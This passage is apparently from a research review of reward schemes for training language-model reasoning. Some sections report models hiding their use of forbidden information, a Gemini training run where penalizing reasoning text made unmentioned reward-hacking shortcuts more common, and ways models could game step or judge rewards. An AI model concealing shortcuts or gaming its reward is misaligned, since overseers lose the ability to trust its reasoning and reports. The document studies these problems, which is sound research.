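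On a less favorable reading, if form alone can raise accuracy, a student can also earn a similarity reward for form alone. Neither the higher accuracy nor the reward shows that the student's steps are valid. For example, when the reward compares traces by their activity labels, two maze logs that describe different searches would score a perfect 1 if their operations came in the same order.

Both readings may be true at once, because a student may benefit from an invalid reference without learning to reason validly.

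*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning text, which is what a person understands from the words, from the reasoning tokens, which store intermediate information for the model's next computation. The tokens might be useful to the model even if the text misleads the reader.

There is also evidence that some content matters a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from the traces for tasks such as multiplication, and accuracy hardly changed. The paper concludes that a trace mainly serves to store intermediate results. This supports comparing formulas, as SPEAR does, more than comparing sentences or activity labels. But the stored results don't have to be readable. On multiplication of two five-digit numbers, traces that packed each intermediate number into a single special token did better than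 the original traces.

Models also copy form from worked examples in the prompt, without any training. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model given a worked example that split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18. The new question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the idea of two groups and concluded that the digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in even positions.

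*From Harm to Help* treats this as a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is true if the number uses each digit once. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even and cannot exceed 16, so it is zero. The model's mistake was copying the claim instead of deriving it. A metric that checks only whether a statement is true or matches the reference would miss that mistake, and a careful reader might too.

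### Whether the answer depends on the trace

If a model's answer is already fixed before it starts to reason, a reward for better reasoning may change only the text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) developed two measures to test this.

The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace short after each token and makes the model answer at once. Let p(k) be the probability of the model's eventual answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p(T) its probability after the full trace. Then

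CIR = average over all k of JS(p(k), p(T))

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. CIR is 0 if cutting the trace never changes the answer's probability.

Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second half. The divergence is 0.53 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability rises after the first tenth instead, CIR is only 0.05. A model that solves the problem quickly and then checks its work therefore gets a low score, even if it needed those first steps.

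The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense without the question. A program deletes the final answer from the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers twice, once from the question and trace together and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Neither measure tests validity. A trace from the wrong maze could have a high CIR if the model uses its tokens for computation, and a clear derivation from a wrong formula could have an SR of 1. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score well with steps missing. Low scores are more informative, since a CIR near zero means the answer hardly depends on the trace, and a low SR means the trace is too vague to follow.

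They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and manipulations of numbers or symbols. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, so outcome training had no consistent effect on either measure. Both usually improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points and tended to decline on tasks with smaller gains. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

To find out whether the model needed its reasoning, the researchers trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were 5 points less accurate on average than those that didn't. On tasks where either measure was higher, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The two measures thus identified tasks where the model had little need for its written reasoning.

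Fine-tuning on a few expert traces before outcome training changed this considerably. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, without teaching the final answers directly. These are the approximate scores at the end of outcome training:

| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
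| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This is some of the best evidence that exposure to good references can make a model use its reasoning. However, the model learned by copying the references, not from a similarity reward. The experiment also had no version with swapped traces, so it's unclear how much the content of the references contributed.

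One example also shows why these measures need a separate check for errors. After fine-tuning and outcome training, a model works through a matrix problem in numbered steps. It crops the matrix and gets a first row of "5 8", but a few lines later writes the row as "5 5". The trace is concrete and easy to follow, but it contradicts itself, unless this is a misprint in the paper.

Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward at full weight raised both measures without expert traces, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could game the SR reward by repeating the question in its trace, since the second model would then have the question in both cases. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues therefore scored the traces again after removing paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved. They did not report a similar test for CIR, which a model could raise by delaying the decisive step. On tasks where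 the starting model almost never succeeded, adding CIR or SR did not reliably help it solve more problems. A similarity reward has an advantage on such tasks, because the reference gives the model information about the solution.

### Explanations that leave out a forbidden cue

The CIR experiments left the model free to use its reasoning or not. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied a case in which an honest explanation lowers the reward. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice mathematics questions and a "math book" containing the solutions, but told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, the model had to fill in a male or female pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a profession mentioned in the sentence.

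To measure whether the model used the forbidden information, the researchers compared its answers to the original prompt with its answers to a counterfactual prompt, which replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word. Another model checked whether the explanation admitted using the information. With ordinary decoding, access to the solution raised accuracy on the mathematics questions by 18.1 points, but the share of explanations that mentioned it rose by only 1.6 points.

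The researchers then used a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. It scored right answers above wrong ones, but gave lower scores to right answers that admitted using the book. They sampled up to 16 responses per question and kept the highest-scoring one.

| Measure | One response (%) | Best of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers | 75.2 | 93.6 |
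| Mathematics: use of the book admitted | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Pronouns: stereotypical answers | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| Pronouns: use of the profession admitted | 23.3 | 30.3 |

The pronoun results are stronger evidence than the mathematics results that selection favored hidden reliance on the cue. The difference in stereotypical answers between the original and neutral prompts grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by 7 points. In mathematics, the corresponding difference in accuracy shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Much of the improvement in mathematics came from choosing better answers in general, not from using the book more.

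Training on the reward model's preferences gave similar results. In seven of eight comparisons, the trained model relied more on the forbidden information, while its admissions of this grew by less or declined. Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model information from the counterfactual test, so its score no longer depended only on the text. This reduced the number of misleading explanations in both tasks.

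A similarity reward has the same weakness because it also depends only on text. It can even penalize a student for admitting a shortcut when it doesn't penalize the shortcut itself. Suppose a reference has four steps, and a student looks up the answer but writes out all four. Its LCS score is 1. If it adds a fifth step admitting that it looked up the answer, the score falls to 2 · 4/9, or 0.89. When every answer in a GRPO group is right, that difference is enough for training to make the admission less probable.

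### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google encountered a related problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning a model wrote before its answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

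During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, but a rough calculation shows how far the wording of the traces and the behavior may have diverged. If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as the associated features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 = 4.1), while the number of openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A reader judging by the vocabulary of the traces would have seen a 61% improvement.

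In a similar Google run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model's output mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty on the text therefore probably caused the decline, although a comparison of two runs cannot rule out other differences.

The penalty directly targeted statements about shortcuts, whereas a similarity reward lowers the score for any content that is not in the reference. A reference solution also shows the model a way to solve the task, which the penalty did not do. A student that learns the teacher's method may have less need for shortcuts.

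A similarity reward puts similar pressure on the text, however, because it also favors a student that doesn't mention its shortcuts. The Gemini run gives no estimate of how strong this effect would be. Researchers could measure it by training a model with a similarity reward on tasks that have a known shortcut, then counting how often the model uses the shortcut and how often it discloses doing so.

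## Rewards designed to credit valid reasoning, and how they compare

Several newer rewards are designed to credit sound reasoning more directly than text similarity does. Some compare meanings instead of wording, while others score solutions against written criteria, use a critic trained on expert traces, or check steps with a logic solver. Most of the studies still measure success by final answers. The main exception, a study of unsound mathematics solutions, counts the flaws before and after changing the reward.

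### Right answers from unsound steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward and examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. After an automated first pass, four annotators sorted these into six types.

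| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writes x = 1003 after confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
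| Irrelevant error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

In one solution, the model has to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive integers n. After two failed guesses, it abruptly tries f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the right answer. Guessing is legitimate, but the model checks this pair only for n = 1. It then tries to show that no other pair works, makes a mistake and gets n² + 1 = n + 1, which it notes is not true for every n. This seems to refute its answer, but it still concludes that the pair is the only solution.

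To find out where Miracle Steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws.

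Mang and colleagues think the model has probably memorized some answers from its original training data and jumps to them when a derivation fails. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that the model may also narrow down the answer from features of the question. In either case, an outcome reward reinforces jumping to the answer as strongly as proving it.

Larger models also produce false positives, meaning right answers with unsound reasoning. The researchers gave four leading 2025 models 32 questions on which the small model's reasoning had been flawed every time it answered correctly. False positives made up 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 by Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. These questions were unusually likely to produce flawed solutions, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

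### Scoring solutions against a rubric

The second half of the study replaces the outcome reward with a score against a rubric, a list of criteria for one problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the rubrics, with instructions to use criteria that any valid method can meet. A criterion might require the solution to check that a denominator isn't zero, or to derive a formula instead of inferring it from a few cases.

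Gemini then scores sample solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter grader learns to predict these scores. During reinforcement learning, the grader scores each solution based on the question and the rubric, and this score is the reward.

Before using the grader, Mang and colleagues compared how well three methods detect false positives. Their grader reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small language model given only descriptions of the six types of flaw and 0.38 for an existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model. SPEAR roughly matches learned graders in accuracy after training, but given these results, that is weak evidence that either recognizes unsound reasoning.

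They then trained the same starting model with each reward for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. The rubric reward led to higher accuracy on all four benchmarks, and the difference was larger when solutions also had to pass Gemini's check of their reasoning. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 to 19 of the 30 problems.

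The flaws in the solutions also changed.

| Type of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Step | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps fell by 71% even though the rubric-trained model solved more problems, so a lack of right answers cannot explain the decline. Irrelevant errors became more common, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips.

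This is direct evidence that changing the reward can change how a model reasons, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the results. If Gemini misses a type of error, the grader will probably learn to miss it too, and the final evaluation will not reveal it. The researchers partly address this by comparing Gemini's judgments with those of human experts, finding an F1 of 0.90 and no bias toward the rubric-trained model.

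Gemini's ability is also hard to separate from the effect of the rubrics, because the study has no run in which Gemini, or a grader trained on its scores, judges solutions without a rubric. Mang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The rubric reward made solutions longer, and the added length may be padding. The researchers argue that it isn't, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). But padding could produce the same correlation. A better test would measure whether the grader gives higher scores to longer solutions of equal quality.

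### Other ways to compare with a reference

A rubric sets aside the reference solution as a standard. *DRT* keeps it but has a judge model compare meanings instead of wording. GPT-5.1 writes the references and rejects any with a wrong answer, an unsupported claim about the image or an unjustified step. The judge, Qwen3-235B, then counts four things in each rollout:

- reference steps that the rollout reproduces in substance
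- reproduced steps that rely on invented values or unsupported assumptions
- steps that help to solve the problem, even if they are divided up differently from the reference
- valid extra steps, such as checking a result or ruling out an alternative

A right answer earns 0.9, and a wrong one earns 0.8 times the share of reference steps matched. Unsupported matches can reduce either amount by up to half. The bonus for useful steps is

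bonus = 0.3 × share of reference steps matched × (useful steps / reference steps, up to 1)

Another bonus, of up to 0.12 for extra steps, applies only to longer problems. Both bonuses depend on the share of matched steps, so a useful step earns nothing if the solution matches no reference steps. The table applies the formula to a reference with eight steps, leaving out the format reward and the bonus for extra steps.

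| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, all eight steps matched and supported | 1.20 |
| Right answer by another valid method, no steps matched | 0.90 |
| Right answer by a guess with invented steps, none matched | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, seven steps matched and supported | 0.93 |

In this extreme case, the reward ranks a nearly complete but wrong solution above a valid alternative. It also gives the valid solution the same reward as a guess, because the penalty for unsupported claims applies only to steps that match the reference.

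In training, the extra terms improved accuracy modestly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for format and answers averaged 64.5% on five tests of image, video and text reasoning. Adding credit for matched steps raised the average to 66.1%, and then adding the bonuses raised it to 67.2%. With another starting model, which wrote longer reasoning, the full reward improved the average by only 0.6 points over the answer reward.

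*DRT* also measures the share of useful steps that rely on unsupported assumptions or invented visual evidence. That share was lower with step-level rewards than with rewards for answers alone, which supports the design more directly than accuracy does. But GPT-5.1 both produced the references and made this measurement, so an independent check would be more convincing.

In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) compare a rollout with an expert solution by how training on each would change the model. They argue that if two solutions use the same reasoning, training on either should push the model in a similar direction. Calculating the full change would take too much computation, so they use only the last layer.

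For each token, the method multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. One is the last layer's input, and the other measures how a small change in each input would affect the model's error in predicting the next token. Averaging over all tokens and scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector for the whole solution. The alignment b is the cosine between this vector and the expert's. Only right answers can earn a bonus:

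reward = 1 + 0.5 × max(0, b − average b of the right answers in the group)

Wrong answers get 0, apart from format penalties, so they can't earn anything by resembling the expert's solution. As with other bonuses limited to right answers, a group with only wrong answers gets no signal.

The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt, averaged over ten training runs, first with ordinary GRPO and then with the alignment bonus. The training questions were all mathematical, so GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, measure whether the improvement carries over to other subjects.

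| Test | Questions | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 7.96 → 8.76 | 6.99 → 8.14 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 3.83 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 6.00 |
| HMMT 2026 | 33 | 2.42 → 3.18 | 4.24 → 5.15 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 6.83 → 8.50 | 8.00 → 9.17 |
| GPQA | 198 | 28.31 → 30.88 | 32.83 → 34.85 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 48.17 → 50.58 | 52.44 → 54.72 |

The paper emphasizes relative gains of up to 52%, which are large partly because the starting scores are so low. On the mathematics tests, the table shows improvements of 0.8 to 1.7 points. But they appear in every comparison, and ten runs per method make them more reliable than most results of this size. The 2.4-point gain on MMLU-Pro is the clearest because it represents about 290 questions. The extra calculation adds 8.3% to training time.

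The score appears to measure whether a solution uses the expert's method, not whether it is valid. Zheng and colleagues compared correct rollouts on six problems with more than one known method. Average alignment was 0.45 for rollouts that used the expert's method and 0.13 for those that used another. For example, a correct solution that found an equilateral triangle's corners with distance formulas scored far below one that rotated complex numbers.

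Suppose a group has four right answers, two with an alignment of 0.45 and two with 0.13. Their average is 0.29, so the rewards are 1.08, 1.08, 1 and 1. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the alternative method in the last two answers less probable. During training, the average alignment of right answers rose from 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers intend this because they expect the experts' concise methods to work better.

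The six comparisons also don't separate method from wording, since different methods use different terms and formulas. Rewording a solution without changing its method would show how much the wording matters. There is also no comparison with a plain text-similarity bonus that, like the alignment bonus, applies only to right answers. The alignment bonus might work largely because of that restriction, with the gradients contributing little. When the researchers rewarded alignment alone, without the outcome reward, accuracy fell well below that of ordinary GRPO.

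### Learning the reward from expert traces

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from examples of good behavior to a reward that would explain them. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train a critic, a network that estimates the probability D that a trace belongs to the good examples. The reward is

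r = log(D / (1 − D))

It is 0 when D is 0.5 and about 2.2 when D is 0.9. Training alternates between the critic and the model, so the critic keeps learning from the model's latest traces.

Fanconi and colleagues train a critic on good and bad reasoning traces. The good examples are expert traces and model traces whose answers match the expert's. The bad examples are model traces with other answers and expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. Both groups contain both writing styles, so style alone is less useful for telling them apart. If all expert traces were labeled good and all model traces bad, the critic could succeed by detecting the expert's style.

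In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 31% of GSM8K questions correctly with the obvious labels, and the reward's correlation with correct answers was only 0.18. Using answer agreement raised accuracy to 56% and the correlation to 0.47. Adding deliberate errors hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the reward's correlation with correct answers to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with the required format from 0.28 to 0.11.

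The main experiments trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models. For the critic's reward, it uses the version that scores only the end of the trace.

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert traces | 71.1 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| Critic's reward | 85.6 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
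| Outcome reward | 88.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |

On GSM8K, the critic's reward did much better than fine-tuning, and on the other tests it did about the same. The outcome reward was best for every model and test, even against the best of three versions of the critic's reward. Fanconi and colleagues intend their method for tasks without a way to check answers. However, the method labels traces by comparing their answers with the expert's, and wherever that comparison is possible, the comparison itself could serve as an outcome reward.

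Scoring every token did not help training. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% accuracy on GSM8K when the critic scored only the end of the trace, and 38.4% when it scored every token. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

The critic was better at finding errors than at training models to avoid them. In one test, the researchers took correct GSM8K solutions and changed one operator or number without changing the final answer. The reward dropped most sharply within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11% or 12% by chance. This measures something close to validity, because every trace still has the right answer. But the critic was trained on the same kind of error, and an invalid argument without an altered symbol may be much harder to find.

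### Rewards that need no reference rationale

A reward can also depend on an argument's structure, with no comparison to another solution. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which data support a claim and a warrant explains why they do. A small classifier labels each sentence of a trace with one or more of eight roles, including claim, data, warrant, qualifier (an expression of doubt) and monitoring (the model's comments on its own progress).

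The score has two parts:

score = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity is the average match between each sentence's labels and a list of acceptable combinations. Transition coherence rises with the share of good transitions, such as data followed by a claim, and falls with the share of bad ones, such as monitoring followed by a qualifier.

Kim and Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy by itself, so both training runs included the same reward for length.

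| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.75 | 55.80 |
| Accuracy and length | 77.86 | 57.93 |
| Accuracy, length and argument structure | 84.69 | 59.90 |

The structure score raised accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points, or about 90 questions. Extra length is unlikely to explain the gain, but the control does not rule out tone. A plain claim gets a state score of 1, while a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. Changing "This is probably 12" to "This is 12" would double the sentence's state score, even if the right number is 14. A reward that only discouraged hedging might have improved accuracy as much.

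Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score highly. The score also penalizes a model that reaches the right answer hesitantly, even if the hesitation was justified.

Their other evidence is a correlation of 0.74 between the score and accuracy across 273 combinations of model and benchmark. This may partly reflect difficulty, since models probably hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard tests. The classifier is also imprecise. Its average F1 against human labels was 0.67, and it was least accurate for warrants, the part of an argument that explains why a conclusion follows.

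Another kind of reward depends on how probable a trace makes the reference answer. VeriFree, for example, uses

reward = π(a\* | x, z)

where x is the question, z the model's reasoning and a\* the reference answer. A program doesn't have to decide whether two differently worded answers agree, and a trace can earn partial credit by making the right answer more probable. In the driving experiments described earlier, two rewards of this kind produced no improvement, though both had technical faults.

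This reward does not check whether the reasoning is valid. After either pen answer, the final "8 euros" is almost certain, so both traces would get a reward close to 1. If the target is the reference rationale instead of the answer, the reward again depends on resemblance to one solution, measured through the model's probabilities.

### Checking each step with a solver

When a problem can be written in formal logic, a program can test whether a step follows from what came before it. *Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of statements true. To check a step, Z3 can search for a case in which everything before the step is true but the step is false. If no such case exists, the step follows.

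The false proof in the opening section goes from a = b and (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) to a + b = b. When a = b = 1, the first two equations are true, since both sides of the second are zero, but the third becomes 2 = 1. A solver can find this counterexample and reject the step. It can also reject 4 × 3 = 14 and accept the pen-by-pen subtraction, so this reward would rank the two pen answers correctly.

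If only validity were rewarded, a model could fill its trace with true but useless steps such as "x = x", which follows from anything. *Rubric as Reward* therefore combines five criteria: the answer, the validity of the steps according to Z3, the format, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning. A program can check the first three, but the other two require judgment. The experiments compare five reward conditions for a 3-billion-parameter model on logical reasoning.

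The solver also checks only the formal version of a problem. If the translation from ordinary language leaves out a condition or changes a word such as "some" to "all", every step can be valid for the wrong problem. Proof assistants such as Lean can likewise verify an entire mathematical proof, but not whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Medical images and everyday questions usually have no complete formal version.

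### Whether models can game these rewards

A reward that relies on a judge or critic is vulnerable to that network's mistakes. Under the reward for human-like critiques, for example, a model could raise the judge's count of matching points by repeating itself.

*Chasing the Tail* argues that mistakes matter most among the highest-scoring responses. As training improves the model, its rollouts cluster at the top of the scale, where the reward has to distinguish excellent responses from merely good ones. With the grader of Mang and colleagues, 98.2% of solutions that scored 0 were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10. If every rollout in a group scores 10, the grader cannot favor the sound solutions over the others. Mang and colleagues also note that their grader stays fixed while the model changes.

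*DRT* tests whether a model has overfitted to its judge. The researchers saved rollouts for 1,000 training questions at the start, middle and end of training, then had two models from other companies score them with the same references and instructions. The table shows the average reward.

| Judge | Start | End | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (used in training) | 0.602 | 0.920 | 0.318 |
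| GPT-5.5 | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.267 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.618 | 0.891 | 0.273 |

The other judges' scores show about 85% of the improvement. The remaining 15% may mean that the model had begun to learn what Qwen overrates. Disagreement about the number of matched steps also grew, from about 1.1 steps per rollout to 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 1.7 for Gemini. Still, the three judges' rewards remained closely correlated, so any gaming over these 200 steps was mild. The test can't detect errors that all three judges share.

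A weak judge did more damage. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained model averaged 63.5%, below the 64.5% it reached without step-level rewards. Its responses were also more than twice as long as with the largest Qwen judge (449 tokens versus 207). According to the paper, smaller judges are worse at recognizing which steps are useful. The longer responses are consistent with the model earning credit for unnecessary steps, but the researchers did not check them for padding. With every judge of 14 billion parameters or more, the model averaged at least 66.2%.

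Learned critics can fail in a similar way. In some runs by Fanconi and colleagues, especially those that rewarded individual tokens, the critic's reward rose without a lasting improvement in accuracy. The researchers noticed because they tracked accuracy on separate questions, which is impossible on a task where nobody can check the answers.

None of these tests is designed to break the reward. A more demanding test would train a model for much longer against a fixed judge while people checked a sample of steps. It could also include the causal measures described earlier, since reading the reasoning alone can't show whether the answer depends on it.

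### The rewards side by side

The studies use different models, questions and baselines, so the methods cannot be ranked by the size of their gains. The table compares what each reward checks and what it requires.

| Reward | What it checks | What it needs | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, Mang and colleagues | Criteria written for each problem | A strong model to write rubrics and score examples, and a trained grader | Competition and other advanced mathematics |
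| Step matching, *DRT* | The answer, and whether steps match the reference in meaning and have support | Verified reference rationales and a large judge model | Image, video and text reasoning |
| Gradient alignment, Zheng and colleagues | Whether a right answer would change the model in the same way as an expert's solution | One expert solution per problem and an answer check | Competition mathematics, science and general knowledge |
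| Learned critic, Fanconi and colleagues | Whether a trace resembles those with the expert's answer more than those with errors | Expert traces and a critic trained alongside the model | School mathematics, general knowledge and medicine |
| Argument structure, Kim and Yang | The roles and order of sentences, with separate rewards for accuracy and length | A sentence classifier and an answer check | School mathematics and science |
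| Probability of the reference result | How probable the trace makes the known result | A reference result and access to the model's probabilities | Predicting a car's path, in the driving experiments |
| Logic solver, *Rubric as Reward* | Whether each step follows, along with the answer, format, use of premises and completeness | A formal version of the steps, and judgment for two of the criteria | Logical reasoning |
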